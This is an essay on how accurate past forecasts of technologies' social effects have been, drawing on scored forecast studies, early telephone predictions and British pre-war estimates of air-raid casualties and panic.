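# How reliable are forecasts of the social effects of technologies that do not yet exist?

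## What a forecast of consequences claims, and how it can be scored

A consequence forecast is a claim about what a technology will do to people and institutions. Forecasters usually also claim that someone will build the technology, but that is a separate claim. People have made consequence forecasts about bomber aircraft, atomic power, automation and artificial intelligence, often long before the technology existed, and governments have acted on them. We can judge from their record whether the forecasts deserved that trust, but only if we know what each one claimed and what would count against it.

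The American sociologist Daniel Bell made a typical forecast of consequences in 1967. Bell chaired the Commission on the Year 2000, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had set up to think about the next 33 years. The group's first papers appeared in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus*. Bell expected a national "computer utility", with tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices connected to giant central computers. People would use it to look up information, order goods and settle bills. Bell thought the social and economic consequences would be huge, but would affect intellectual life and organisations more than anyone's daily routine.

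### Four links

That forecast makes four claims, each of which could be false even if the others were true. It claims that engineers will build the system (capability), that people will use it for searching and shopping (use), that this use will change organisations and intellectual life (effect), and that the reactions of people, firms and governments will leave that effect largely intact (response). Bell mentioned response only in passing, by remarking that Americans had yet to decide whether to create the utility as a single system.

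Bell did rather well on capability and use. By 2000 tens of millions of American households were online, and people were searching and shopping there. However, they used personal computers on a decentralised network, with no national utility, and Bell's number was too low by a factor of about a thousand. The forecast of effects is hard to score. One could argue either way about whether the internet changed organisations more than daily life, because Bell offered no measure of either change. Effects seem to be harder to forecast in general. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found predictions of them significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change.

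Part of the reason may be arithmetic. If a forecaster gives each of four links a probability of 0.8, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. A forecaster who is fairly confident in every link should therefore still consider the whole forecast slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

This calculation is correct only if each 0.8 is the probability that a link holds given that the earlier links held. If the forecaster instead judged each link on its own, the probability that the whole chain holds could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if one circumstance, such as very cheap computing, makes all four links hold or all four fail. It is 0.2 if no two links can fail together, because the four 0.2 chances of failure then add up to 0.8. The figure of 0.41 applies if the links are independent.

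The product also understates the chance of an effect that several routes could produce. If two routes are independent and each has a probability of 0.41, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.65. If both need the same capability and diverge only afterwards, the chance is about 0.61. A forecast that offices will need fewer typists is therefore more likely to be right than one that a particular machine will replace them.

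Whoever divides the story into steps also chooses how many steps there are. If the same story has twenty steps, each with a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.36. A low product is weak evidence against a forecast unless the story really could fail at those steps.

### Conditional forecasts

Many forecasters predict only what effect a capability would have if it arrived, not whether it will arrive. Bell did this with weather modification, which he thought was "still only on the horizon". He wrote that if it became possible, working out the economic and social arrangements would pose difficult problems. Donald Schon, another contributor to the Daedalus issue, used "projection" for a similar kind of claim about technology itself. His example was that numerically controlled knitting machines would spread through the American clothing industry if the market for knitted goods kept growing at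 its current rate.

There is a good case for taking capability as given. The three remaining links, at 0.8 each, then have a joint probability of 0.51 instead of 0.41. A lawyer or an economist can also say something useful about who would own the rain without guessing at the physics. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann has objected that readers soon forget that the capability is only assumed, but this objection is as much to how people use such forecasts as to the forecasts themselves.

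Nobody can score a conditional forecast until its condition comes true. No government controls the weather on the scale Bell had in mind, so his remark can't yet be judged right or wrong. Suppose someone makes ten conditional forecasts, four of the conditions come true, and the effect follows in three of those four cases. The score is three out of four, because the other six forecasts haven't been tested. Counting those six as mistakes would wrongly lower the score to three out of ten, and counting them as correct, as formal logic does with any "if–then" statement whose "if" is false, would wrongly raise it to nine out of ten.

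Three out of four is still weak evidence for trusting the other six, because four cases are very few and probably not typical. The conditions that come true soonest tend to involve technologies similar to existing ones, whose effects are presumably easier to foresee.

Four grades are enough to sort forecasts of this kind. A forecast *held up* if its condition came true and the effect followed, in the direction and at roughly the size the forecaster gave. It *partly held up* if some of the effect followed, or if the direction was right but the size, timing or people affected were wrong. It *failed* if the condition came true and the effect did not follow. It is *untested* if the condition has not come true. Bell's computer utility partly held up, and his remark about the weather is untested. If a forecaster promises a machine that never appears, the promise failed but the forecast of its social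 effects is untested, so the two need separate grades.

### Technology assessment and Collingridge's dilemma

Governments have paid for forecasts of this kind since the 1960s. The work, called technology assessment, is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, including indirect ones. It grew out of the forecasting that think tanks such as RAND did in the 1950s to help corporations and government agencies plan their investments. The aim shifted towards warning after the public began to worry about side effects. *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment* (Van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues, 1998) quotes a definition by the analyst Joseph Coates that emphasises consequences that are "unintended, indirect or delayed".

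In Washington the chief advocate was Emilio Daddario, who chaired a House subcommittee on science. His aims were more modest than that definition suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, his 1967 statement directed assessors mainly to short-term effects that they could predict "with a useful degree of probability". They were to treat people's values and political motives as fixed, because these change slowly and are hard to predict. One academic still told the subcommittee in 1970 that the exercise was "conceptually impossible", arguing that societies are so interconnected that no committee could trace a technology's direct and derivative effects even in the past.

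Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. The Office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress withdrew its funding. *The OTA Legacy*, the Office's own account, gives its closing date as 29 September 1995. Critics complained of slow reports, bias and duplicated work. The Congressional Research Service does not list wrong forecasts among the main complaints.

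Much of this work was not about foreseeing the effects of technologies that do not yet exist. The same history cites a survey from the mid-1970s that found ten times as many assessments that began with a problem as began with a new technology. Practitioners were also losing faith in the original aim of predicting all of a technology's effects. According to van den Ende and colleagues, the oil crises made many assessments worthless, including some that hardly anyone had thought were about energy. Many practitioners turned to advising particular groups, or to influencing designs while engineers were still working on them.

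A retrospective technology assessment compares what people once expected of a technology with what it did. Coates and Finn (1979), in *A Retrospective Technology Assessment*, studied the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. Heyen, Friedewald and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing technological innovations*, describe a related exercise from 1976, on the spread of cars in West Germany between 1953 and 1973. The researchers used the United States between 1919 and 1939 as their guide, and the exercise suggested that predictions from a historical analogy can be very accurate and complete. This is encouraging for forecasts about countries that adopted the car later, but it is little evidence about forecasts for the first country, which had no earlier example to use. The researchers also knew what had happened in West Germany when they chose the American comparison.

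A later German team kept a log of its doubts while assessing three uses of solar energy in advance, and Heyen and colleagues reproduce it. Of the 137 critical notes, about a third concerned time and money, and another third missing data, methods or knowledge. Only 15 per cent concerned limits on what can be predicted in principle. The team could not yet know where it had gone wrong, so the log is evidence of the obstacles it met but doesn't measure the accuracy of its assessment.

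In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge framed such doubts as a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course cheaply but cannot see what it will do. By the time they can see its effects, the economy has adapted to it and change is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people cannot see the effects early because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have turned it into products, spread them widely and fitted them into economic and social life.

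Collingridge stated the first half of the dilemma in two ways, one stronger than the other. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) quotes him as saying that social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as saying only that too little can be known early on about a technology's harms "to warrant controlling its development". A few clear cases of people foreseeing a consequence early, and for good reasons, would refute the first version but not the second. A minister who thinks a harm has a 0.41 chance of happening has foreseen something, but may still not know enough to justify a ban.

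Collingridge's own advice fits the weaker version. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open and prefer choices they could correct later, which requires very little foresight. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, proposed that social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers from the outset. That might make the first warning come sooner, though nobody in the laboratory can observe a use that has not begun.

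### Scoring old forecasts

The simplest problem in scoring is vague wording, such as Bell's "huge" consequences. The scorer has to choose a reading, and a friendly scorer and a hostile one can easily differ by a grade. If the forecast is new, the scorer can ask its author to say in advance what would count as failure. It is too late to do that for an old forecast, so the best a scorer can do is state the reading before giving the grade.

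People remember forecasts selectively. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* retells the story of William Orton, the president of Western Union, who in 1876 declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. People repeat the story because it is funny, but nobody retells the sensible refusals. People also remember strikingly accurate forecasts. H. G. Wells wrote in 1933 that a European war would break out in 1940 over an incident at Danzig, which was very close. The social scientist Fred Charles Iklé, who cites this forecast in a Daedalus essay, adds in a note that later events did not otherwise bear out the ideas in Wells's book. Ordinary misses are forgotten. Daniel Bell pointed out that people had already forgotten the forecast that a newspaper would come out of the television set by facsimile. Anecdotes therefore cannot show how often forecasts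 succeed or fail. Measuring that requires a list of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

Hindsight also changes how people read a forecast's words. Anyone who has used the internet will read it into Bell's computer utility, but a reader in 1967 would more likely have pictured something like the electricity company, selling computing by wire from a central plant. Scorers also drift towards effects they can count, and a tally of jobs and prices could miss most of what people at the time were arguing about. *Making the invisible visible* (Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden, 2019) describes how technology developers similarly play down as "soft" concerns that nobody can quantify, such as whether food is still natural.

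Iklé's essay, *Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?*, raises a more basic doubt about whether predictions should be judged by whether they come true, since many that do are trivial or useless. Someone making a decision needs a "guiding prediction", one that describes the consequences of the available courses of action. By that standard, one set of predictions is better than another if following it leads to a future we like more. Iklé saw the difficulty, which is that a person who buys a Ford never finds out what life with the Chrysler would have been like. This makes the standard almost unusable for judging a historical record, because the advice nobody followed left no results. We can often still answer the cruder question of whether a stated effect followed a stated condition.

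Iklé also separated predicting facts from predicting what the facts will mean to people. A forecaster can get the facts right and still misjudge which of them people will care about. For example, a chemist can predict the boiling point of a new compound quite well without knowing whether anyone will like its smell. A traveller going to Paris has the opposite problem, knowing exactly which temperatures are comfortable but not which will occur. Iklé thought a committee studying the social impact of technology was badly placed to predict either the facts or their meaning. Nearly everyone forecasting in 1967 gave great weight to space exploration, and he wondered whether people in 2000 would take any more notice of a new space exploit than of a new dam in Oklahoma. He also noticed that the Commission's list of topics was almost the same as President Johnson's domestic programme of the year before.

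The last trap is that a forecast can alter what it predicts. Iklé uses elections as the example and credits the economist Herbert Simon with showing that a forecaster can, in principle, correct for this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a candidate would win 56 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that each point above 50 in a published forecast moves half a point of the vote to the underdog. If the forecaster publishes 56, the candidate gets 53 and the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster publishes 54, the candidate gets 56 − ½ × 4, which is 54, and the forecast is right. Finding this number requires knowing how strongly people react to the forecast, and Iklé conceded that the data are often missing. For a technology that does not exist, there are no earlier forecasts and reactions from which to estimate this.

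Warnings are hard to score because the people who issue them usually hope to be wrong. A warning that something will happen if nobody acts is a conditional forecast, and it goes untested when people do act. An unconditional warning about something that people then prevented was wrong as a forecast, even if it did good as a warning. Many old warnings do not make clear which kind was meant. The scorer then has to find out what people did because of the forecast, and what they would have done anyway.

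## Old predictions scored in bulk: 1890 to 2000, and the telephone

Several researchers have taken long lists of old forecasts and checked them item by item. This avoids the main problem with anecdotes, but hit rates for individual forecasters range from 0 to 100 per cent. One scorer gave the futurist Ray Kurzweil 86 per cent and another gave him 7 per cent. Most of the lists cover machines and contain little about how those machines would affect people, so drawing a conclusion about social effects from these numbers takes some work.

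### How often the forecasts came true

George Wise's study bears most directly on the question, because he scored predictions of effects as well as predictions of machines. He compared what Americans had predicted between 1890 and 1940 with what had happened by the 1970s. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on course to. General technical expertise helped a little at best, and expertise in the particular field didn't help at all. Predictions that things would stay as they were did about as well as predictions of change, which is slightly surprising, since one might have expected the more cautious predictions to do better.

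"On their way" is a generous category, because a prediction from 1900 with no date attached can stay in it indefinitely. Wise found that predictions of effects did significantly worse, but in the statistical sense "significantly" means only that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With a large enough sample, even a small gap can be statistically significant.

We should also expect predictions of effects to fail more often than predictions of machines, because an effect depends on the machine being built and on people using it. To find out whether the effects themselves are hard to foresee, a scorer would have to look only at machines that were built and used.

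In 1946 the American sociologist William Ogburn predicted that aviation would slightly reduce the number of births. He reasoned that families had put off having children to afford a car, so some would presumably do the same for an aeroplane. Caslon Analytics quotes this reasoning and Daniel Bell's astonished reaction to it. Ogburn wrongly assumed that private flying would spread as driving had. Very few families ever bought an aeroplane, so his forecast of the effect on births is untested rather than wrong.

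Most later scorers left out social effects. The best-known list they have scored comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. The book grew out of a request from the commission that Bell chaired, which asked Kahn, one of its members, to compile likely developments as a starting point for its work. The book lists a hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by the end of the century.

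Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts score the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the method. Each expert independently rated every item on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What?" for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the hundred items had an average rating of 2 or better, the threshold for counting as accurate. The highest ratings went to cheap high-capacity communication, computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the many uses of lasers. The four lowest-rated items were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, mining by nuclear explosive, and cheap missile defence.

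Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. That wording is somewhat vague, and elsewhere they denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser works out their confidence from the 25 "less likely" items that follow the main hundred. The book describes these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If every item on the main list was more likely than these, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the hundred a probability above 83 per cent. They should then have expected more than 83 successes, but they got about 45.

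It is harder to say whether 45 is a poor score in itself. Muehlhauser notes that no poll from 1967 asked other experts to judge the same hundred items, so we can't tell which ones seemed obvious at the time. The list is also mainly about capability. "Pervasive business use of computers" is at least a forecast about use, but satellite broadcasting could arrive on schedule whether it left viewers better or worse informed. Albright's study therefore mostly tests forecasts of what technology will be able to do, which is only the first step in forecasting its social effects.

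The same is even more plainly true of a study of military forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored them, giving partial credit for forecasts that were partly right. A forecast counted as entirely true if a working system had passed its tests in any developed country, was on sale, or was in at least experimental use, even if it had never been used in combat. The sources also contained forecasts about how armies would fight. Kott and Perconti thought many of these were exceptionally good but didn't score them.

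They judged the overall accuracy to be quite high. Some of their choices probably raised it, such as leaving out statements too vague to assess. Another choice probably lowered it. Where a source had written that a technology might be available if research went well, they scored the claim that it would be available. This was a reasonable way to get a list they could score, but it made the forecasts stronger than what the sources had written.

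Dates are harder to get right than capabilities. Kott and Perconti also review a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1980 for 2000 had to come true between 1994 and 2006. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, and only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more. However, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up that concentrated on longer periods, found forecasts for more than twenty years ahead no less accurate than forecasts for ten. Accuracy may fall early and then level off, or the results may differ only because the two studies scored different forecasts.

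One small exercise came closer to social forecasting. In 1981 researchers predicted that nine developments in American mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. By 2011, according to Kott and Perconti, 13 of the 18 predictions had turned out right. Tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5 per cent of the time. This is mildly encouraging, though the predictions covered a single profession that the forecasters could already observe.

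### Why computing did better

Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's hundred items into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, and no other field got much above half. That one field raised the overall success rate to 45 per cent. If it had supplied 20 of the hundred items, for example, it would account for 16 of the 45 successes, and only 36 per cent of the other 80 items would have been right. Kott and Perconti also found a major difference in accuracy between forecasts of technologies for gathering and processing information and forecasts of technologies with physical effects.

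Albright's explanation is that anyone could see in 1967 that computing was getting steadily cheaper and more capable. He says the trend sustained itself because, as computing got cheaper, more people could afford to experiment with it, and what they learned made it cheaper and more useful again. Human hibernation had no such trend behind it. He advises forecasters to look for such trends and extend them.

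But forecasters who extend trends have often done very badly. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the programmer Dan Luu (2022) scored a number of well-known futurists, and several of the worst relied on exponential growth. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year every year within a decade. Luu points out that the actual gain was then about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Life expectancy had been rising at a steady or slowing rate for decades. In Luu's view, Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, was remarkably prone to declaring a trend important just as it was about to stop.

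Extrapolating from past growth could mislead forecasters even in computing. Kurzweil expected computing's growth to keep accelerating. Luu recalls that chip engineers at the time expected it to slow, because smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the old gains in speed, and that undergraduate courses covered the reasons.

Luu and Albright are probably both right. Albright looked back at a trend that had lasted, and such trends are easy to pick out in hindsight. A forecaster in 1967 had to choose among many rising curves, and the shape of a curve doesn't show when the rise will slow. It helps to know what is driving the trend and what would stop it. Many people knew this about computing, but almost nobody knew it about human lifespan. Such knowledge is a good reason to trust some forecasts of cost and capability decades ahead. It helps much less with forecasts of social effects, since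 people who agree about the price of a computer in thirty years can still disagree completely about what offices will be like.

### The telephone

The telephone is a better test of social foresight, because it was built and nearly everyone came to use it. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool reviewed what inventors, businessmen, journalists and others had written about the telephone between 1876 and the Second World War, and asked which of them had foreseen its effects and by what methods.

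These forecasters had a large advantage over people predicting the effects of a technology that nobody has built. Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated a telephone in 1876, so almost all of these forecasters knew how it worked and roughly what it needed, and many had used one. The telephone is close to a best case, and we should expect forecasts about unbuilt technologies to be less accurate.

Bell's own forecast held up very well. In 1878 he wrote from London to the organisers of a new telephone company and described a network that did not yet exist. Wires from houses, shops and factories would run to a central office, where operators could connect any two of them, and later wires would join cities. He reasoned partly from the gas and water pipes that already ran through large towns, and admitted that the plan was impracticable at the time. But he mainly predicted how people would use the telephone,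 and said little about how using it would affect them.

Other writers expected the telephone to defeat crime. The idea was plausible, since a householder could call the police in seconds and a police station could warn the next town. But criminals could use telephones too, and crime continued. Pool noticed that the forecast had come from journalists and reformers, not from the people building the telephone system or from experts on law enforcement. In the terms used earlier, the forecasters got capability and use right but left out the response.

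A third group thought of the telephone as something to listen to. American Heritage reports that Bell impressed the judges at the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 by reciting Hamlet's soliloquy, and that the first transmission from Boston to New York was "Yankee Doodle" played on an organ. The novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people at home in their slippers, choosing among the entertainments of every city on earth. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that carried news, stock prices, concerts and lectures, and it eventually had more than six thousand subscribers.

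Radio then proved better for broadcasting, and the telephone newspaper had no lasting success. The forecast that people would use the telephone for broadcasting therefore failed, except on a small scale. Bellamy's forecast of the social effect was more accurate and at least partly held up, because people did want to choose their entertainment at home and ended up doing so.

Perhaps the most persistent wrong forecast about communication is that it will reduce total travel. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko writes that knowledgeable observers have predicted this for about two centuries and have been wrong throughout. Travel and communication have grown together. People who can reach more clients by telephone also have more clients to visit. Particular calls may still have replaced particular journeys, and people might have travelled even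 more without telephones.

Odlyzko gives a similar example from the railways, which both supporters and opponents expected to replace the horse. Instead, the number of horses in Britain rose until 1905, because trains carried more and more goods that horses had to haul to the station. Here too, people correctly saw what the new machine could replace but missed how much extra work it would create for horses.

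Pool concluded that the best forecasters had combined technical analysis with market analysis. They asked what the telephone could do, what it would cost, and who would pay for it. This fits Bell, who was writing to investors. It also fits the failed forecasts about crime, which came from people who had mostly thought about what the telephone could do in the right hands.

One reason to be cautious about this conclusion is that some people who thought about markets got them badly wrong. Lee De Forest, who helped make radio practical, said in 1926 that television might be technically feasible but was commercially and financially impossible. William Orton of Western Union had excellent information about the market for messages when he turned down Bell's patents. His company had sent nearly 20 million messages in 1876, and its traffic had more than quadrupled in ten years, but these figures were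 for the telegraph. Both Bell and Orton had thought about the market, but because Bell turned out to be right, it is easy to say afterwards that only he analysed it.

The other reason is that Bell's letter was also a business plan. He and his colleagues set out to build the network he described, and their company held the patents. A forecast is more likely to come true when the forecaster has the means to make it happen. This makes it hard to learn from Bell how to forecast the effects of a technology that someone else will control.

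Pool acknowledged that much remained uncertain even a century later. American Heritage quotes him as saying that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". The telephone made it easier to put thousands of office workers in a skyscraper, since nobody had to carry their messages up and down, but it also helped firms and families move out of the centre. There is therefore some support both for forecasts of denser cities and for forecasts of more spread-out ones. We can't grade these forecasts because we don't know what cities would have looked like without the telephone.

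### Why the gradings disagree

Luu is the harshest of the scorers. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing people for their successes or failures, and scored those whose predictions were old enough and clear enough to judge. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent right and the British futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Buckminster Fuller got nothing right, though Luu found few of his predictions to check. Luu gave Kurzweil 7 per cent, using the same list for which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had reported 86 per cent. Diamandis had counted 115 of the 147 predictions as correct and included another 12 that were off by only a year or two.

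Since the forecasts are all Kurzweil's, a gap of that size has to come from how scorers read them, and vague wording leaves a lot of room for different readings. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives a forecast from 1964 that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew throughout that period, so the forecast was right if "wide" means thousands of people but wrong by decades if it means billions. A forecast from 1977 that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 leaves scorers much less room for interpretation. Most social effects, like wide access, are harder to define precisely than fuel economy.

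The most prominent favourable verdict came from Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He had claimed that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and some people doubted him because past thinkers had been so bad at prediction. Karnofsky (2022) replied to them in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three science fiction writers who are famous for their stories and not for being right. Arb gathered about a third of their non-fiction, pulled out several hundred predictions and scored each for accuracy and difficulty. Karnofsky looked almost entirely at predictions for thirty years ahead or more. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35 per cent.

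Karnofsky calls this "fine" but admits that he has no clear benchmark for the word. He was impressed by Asimov, whose predictions were detailed and not obvious. He was less impressed by Heinlein, who earned some of his points by predicting that there would be no time travel. Heinlein also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it, so a scorer who found only the first prediction would rate him higher.

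Luu's futurists and Karnofsky's writers were different people making different kinds of prediction, so their scores don't contradict each other. A forecaster's hit rate depends on how bold the predictions are as well as on how much the forecaster knows. Many of Luu's futurists built careers on bold claims, which by definition most informed people think unlikely. The economist Bryan Caplan, by contrast, scored 100 per cent in Luu's grading, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

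In *What Next?*, Etheredge (1997) recalls an essay in which Pool imagined three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Pool would predict the third, but he would also predict that he was going to be wrong, since the chance of that was 0.6. A forecaster who knew the probabilities exactly and faced a hundred such choices would get about 40 right. So Wise's "fewer than half" and Albright's 45 per cent don't show that the forecasters were incompetent. Kahn and Wiener can be faulted, though, for expecting to be right about nearly everything.

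Luu also draws a conclusion about expertise that seems to conflict with Wise's. The good forecasters he found, such as the programmer Steve Yegge (50 per cent) and the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes. But nobody on the Wikipedia list had done well, so Luu picked these people from memory, which he says may have introduced biases. Wise's comparison of experts with non-experts across a whole body of predictions is a better test, because anyone who looks for experts who turned out to be right will find some. The leaders of Microsoft, like Bell, could also help make their predictions come true.

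H. G. Wells received the highest marks of any forecaster of social change. In *Anticipations* (1901) he tried to predict how faster transport and new machines would change cities, classes, families and war. Paul Crabtree, a retired government analyst, graded the book in 2007 for the magazine *The Futurist*. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, Crabtree found about 80 per cent of its dozens of predictions at least partly right and 60 per cent "extremely accurate". Wells expected most people to travel in independent road vehicles and railways to carry only heavy freight. He also expected cities to spread enormously, marriage to decline and more couples to remain childless.

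This is the best evidence among these gradings that someone can foresee social effects decades ahead. Cars were rare in 1901, but Wells saw how cheap, fast travel would reshape cities. His forecast for New York partly held up by the standard used for the other cases. He expected about 40 million people in the metropolitan area, which had 19 million when Crabtree wrote. The grades for other predictions depend more on the scorer. Wells thought technology would create a growing class of poor people whom nobody could educate or employ, and whether that came true is partly a political question. Crabtree was also grading a man remembered for his foresight, the kind of selection that Karnofsky and Luu tried to avoid.

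Crabtree noticed two large gaps in the book. Wells expected a version of Unitarian Protestantism to dominate and didn't foresee that other faiths might rise, and it apparently never occurred to him that nearly as many women as men might go out to work. The second omission affects much of what he did predict, since women's work changed marriage, family size and the daily movement of people in and out of cities. But a score based on the predictions he made leaves it out. To count it, the scorer would need a separate list of the century's main social changes, drawn up before reading the book.

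## Air raids: the casualties and panic expected before 1939

In 1937 a British government committee assumed that sixty days of German bombing might kill 600,000 people and injure another 1.2 million. Over the entire Second World War, German bombs, rockets and long-range guns killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain. Officials had also expected mass panic, which did not happen. They recorded much of their reasoning, so we can see which parts were wrong.

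Like the telephone's early forecasters, these planners could study an existing machine, and bombers had already attacked London. But nobody had yet seen a modern air force bomb a major city for weeks, so the planners had to estimate the effects from a handful of small raids.

### Fifty casualties per ton

In *Problems of Social Policy*, the official history of Britain's wartime social services, Richard Titmuss (1950) traces the casualty estimates to 1924. That year the Air Staff, the senior planners of the Royal Air Force, looked at sixteen night raids on London in 1917 and 1918 that had killed 270 people and injured 818. They believed the raiders had dropped 21 tons of bombs, which meant about 52 casualties per ton. They rounded this to 50 and told other departments to expect that many casualties for every ton dropped on a crowded city, a third of them deaths.

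They also had to estimate the tonnage of bombs that an enemy could drop. The heaviest raid of the First World War had dropped three tons on London. In 1922 Lord Balfour, who chaired the Committee of Imperial Defence, thought that an enemy on the Continent could drop 75 tons a day. The Air Staff's estimate rose to 150 tons a day in 1934 and 644 in 1937. For the 1937 estimate, they expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, which together could carry 2,250 tons a day. They subtracted a third for attacks on France, leaving 1,500 tons, and then made further deductions for bad weather, British defences and forced landings. They also said that Germany might try to drop as much as 3,500 tons on the first day.

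The committee's estimate follows from these two numbers. At fifty casualties per ton, 1.8 million casualties in sixty days implies 36,000 tons, or 600 tons a day, close to the Air Staff's 644. Other departments used the same ratio. According to Titmuss, the Ministry of Health estimated it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office calculated that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and thought it would have to bury people in mass graves instead.

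The ratio was a poor summary even of the sixteen raids. Titmuss points out that another official history put the tonnage at about 24.5. Shells from British anti-aircraft guns had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to a shelter in the East End had caused another 28. Excluding those 158 casualties and using the higher tonnage gives a ratio of about 38. One disaster, at a printing works in Long Acre, caused more than a tenth of all the casualties. The planners also kept the ratio fixed, although fewer people would be left to hit each day as residents fled the city.

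In 1938 the Home Office raised its estimate of casualties per ton of bombs from 50 to 72, after reports that 42 tons had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March. About six months later it received figures for almost the whole of the Spanish Civil War, which showed 730 tons dropped on Barcelona and 17.2 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not establish whether all the departments concerned saw these figures, or how they interpreted them.

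By 1937 most senior civil servants no longer knew where the figure of fifty had come from, but Titmuss found that the Ministry of Health's new hospital division did not believe the Air Ministry's estimates. Its staff asked whether any country could go on fighting with casualties on that scale. They didn't feel qualified to argue with the Air Ministry, so they asked the minister who coordinated defence, and he repeated the latest figures.

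### Why planners expected panic

There was much less evidence for the forecast of panic. Titmuss went through many thousands of official papers and found almost no sign that it rested on much more than "instinctive opinion". The main evidence was that more than 100,000 people sheltered in the London Underground night after night in the winter of 1917–18, and once as many as 300,000. Edgar Jones (2015) explains in *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* that this worried the government enough for it to set up a committee on air-raid precautions in 1924. The committee concluded that the effect of bombing on morale would be "out of all proportion" to the physical damage.

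But a calm person would also go underground during an air raid. Germany intended its 1917–18 bombing campaign to break British morale, but the campaign produced no sustained public demand to end the war. Jones quotes an October 1917 letter in which Lilian Clark, who lived in west London, wrote that she had "got past the stage of being nervous". So the planners had some evidence that people get used to bombing, but they gave more weight to the crowds in the stations.

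Forecasters also drew on the ideas of the surgeon Wilfred Trotter, who argued in a best-selling book that civilians lacked the discipline of soldiers and would collapse into a mob under prolonged danger (Jones 2016, *Air raids and the crowd*). Psychiatrists reasoned in much the same way. Titmuss notes that they relied on observations of servicemen in the previous war, sometimes only those who had broken down, and assumed that civilians would do worse because they had no uniform, training or officers.

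In October 1938 eighteen psychiatrists and other specialists sent the Ministry of Health a report suggesting that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss puts this at three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic illness in the first six months, about three times the 1.2 million people the 1937 committee expected bombs to injure. In May 1939 Emilio Mira, a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona, told the Ministry that he had seen no marked increase in acute mental illness during the civil war and that hysteria was very rare. The better Spanish evidence on casualty figures also arrived only months before the war.

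### How many people the bombs killed and injured

Germany did not attack London in September 1939. The main raids began a year later and lasted about eight months. According to Titmuss, Germany had dropped about 57,000 tons of bombs on the United Kingdom by the end of 1941, more than the 36,000 tons implied by the 1937 estimate. The planners were wrong about how fast the bombs would come and where they would fall. They had expected nearly 10,000 tons on London in the first fortnight, but German aircraft dropped less than that on London in the entire war.

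At fifty casualties per ton, 57,000 tons of bombs would have caused 2.85 million casualties. The tables in Titmuss's appendix give about 187,000 for 1940 and 1941, or roughly three per ton, so the multiplier was about fifteen times too high for the country as a whole. But the Air Staff had meant it only for crowded cities. In London and other large cities the true ratio was between 15 and 20, about a third of what they had expected. The rest of the gap arose because many bombs fell where few people lived. Within London, a ton caused about twenty casualties in districts with more than forty people to the acre, and about three in districts with fewer than five.

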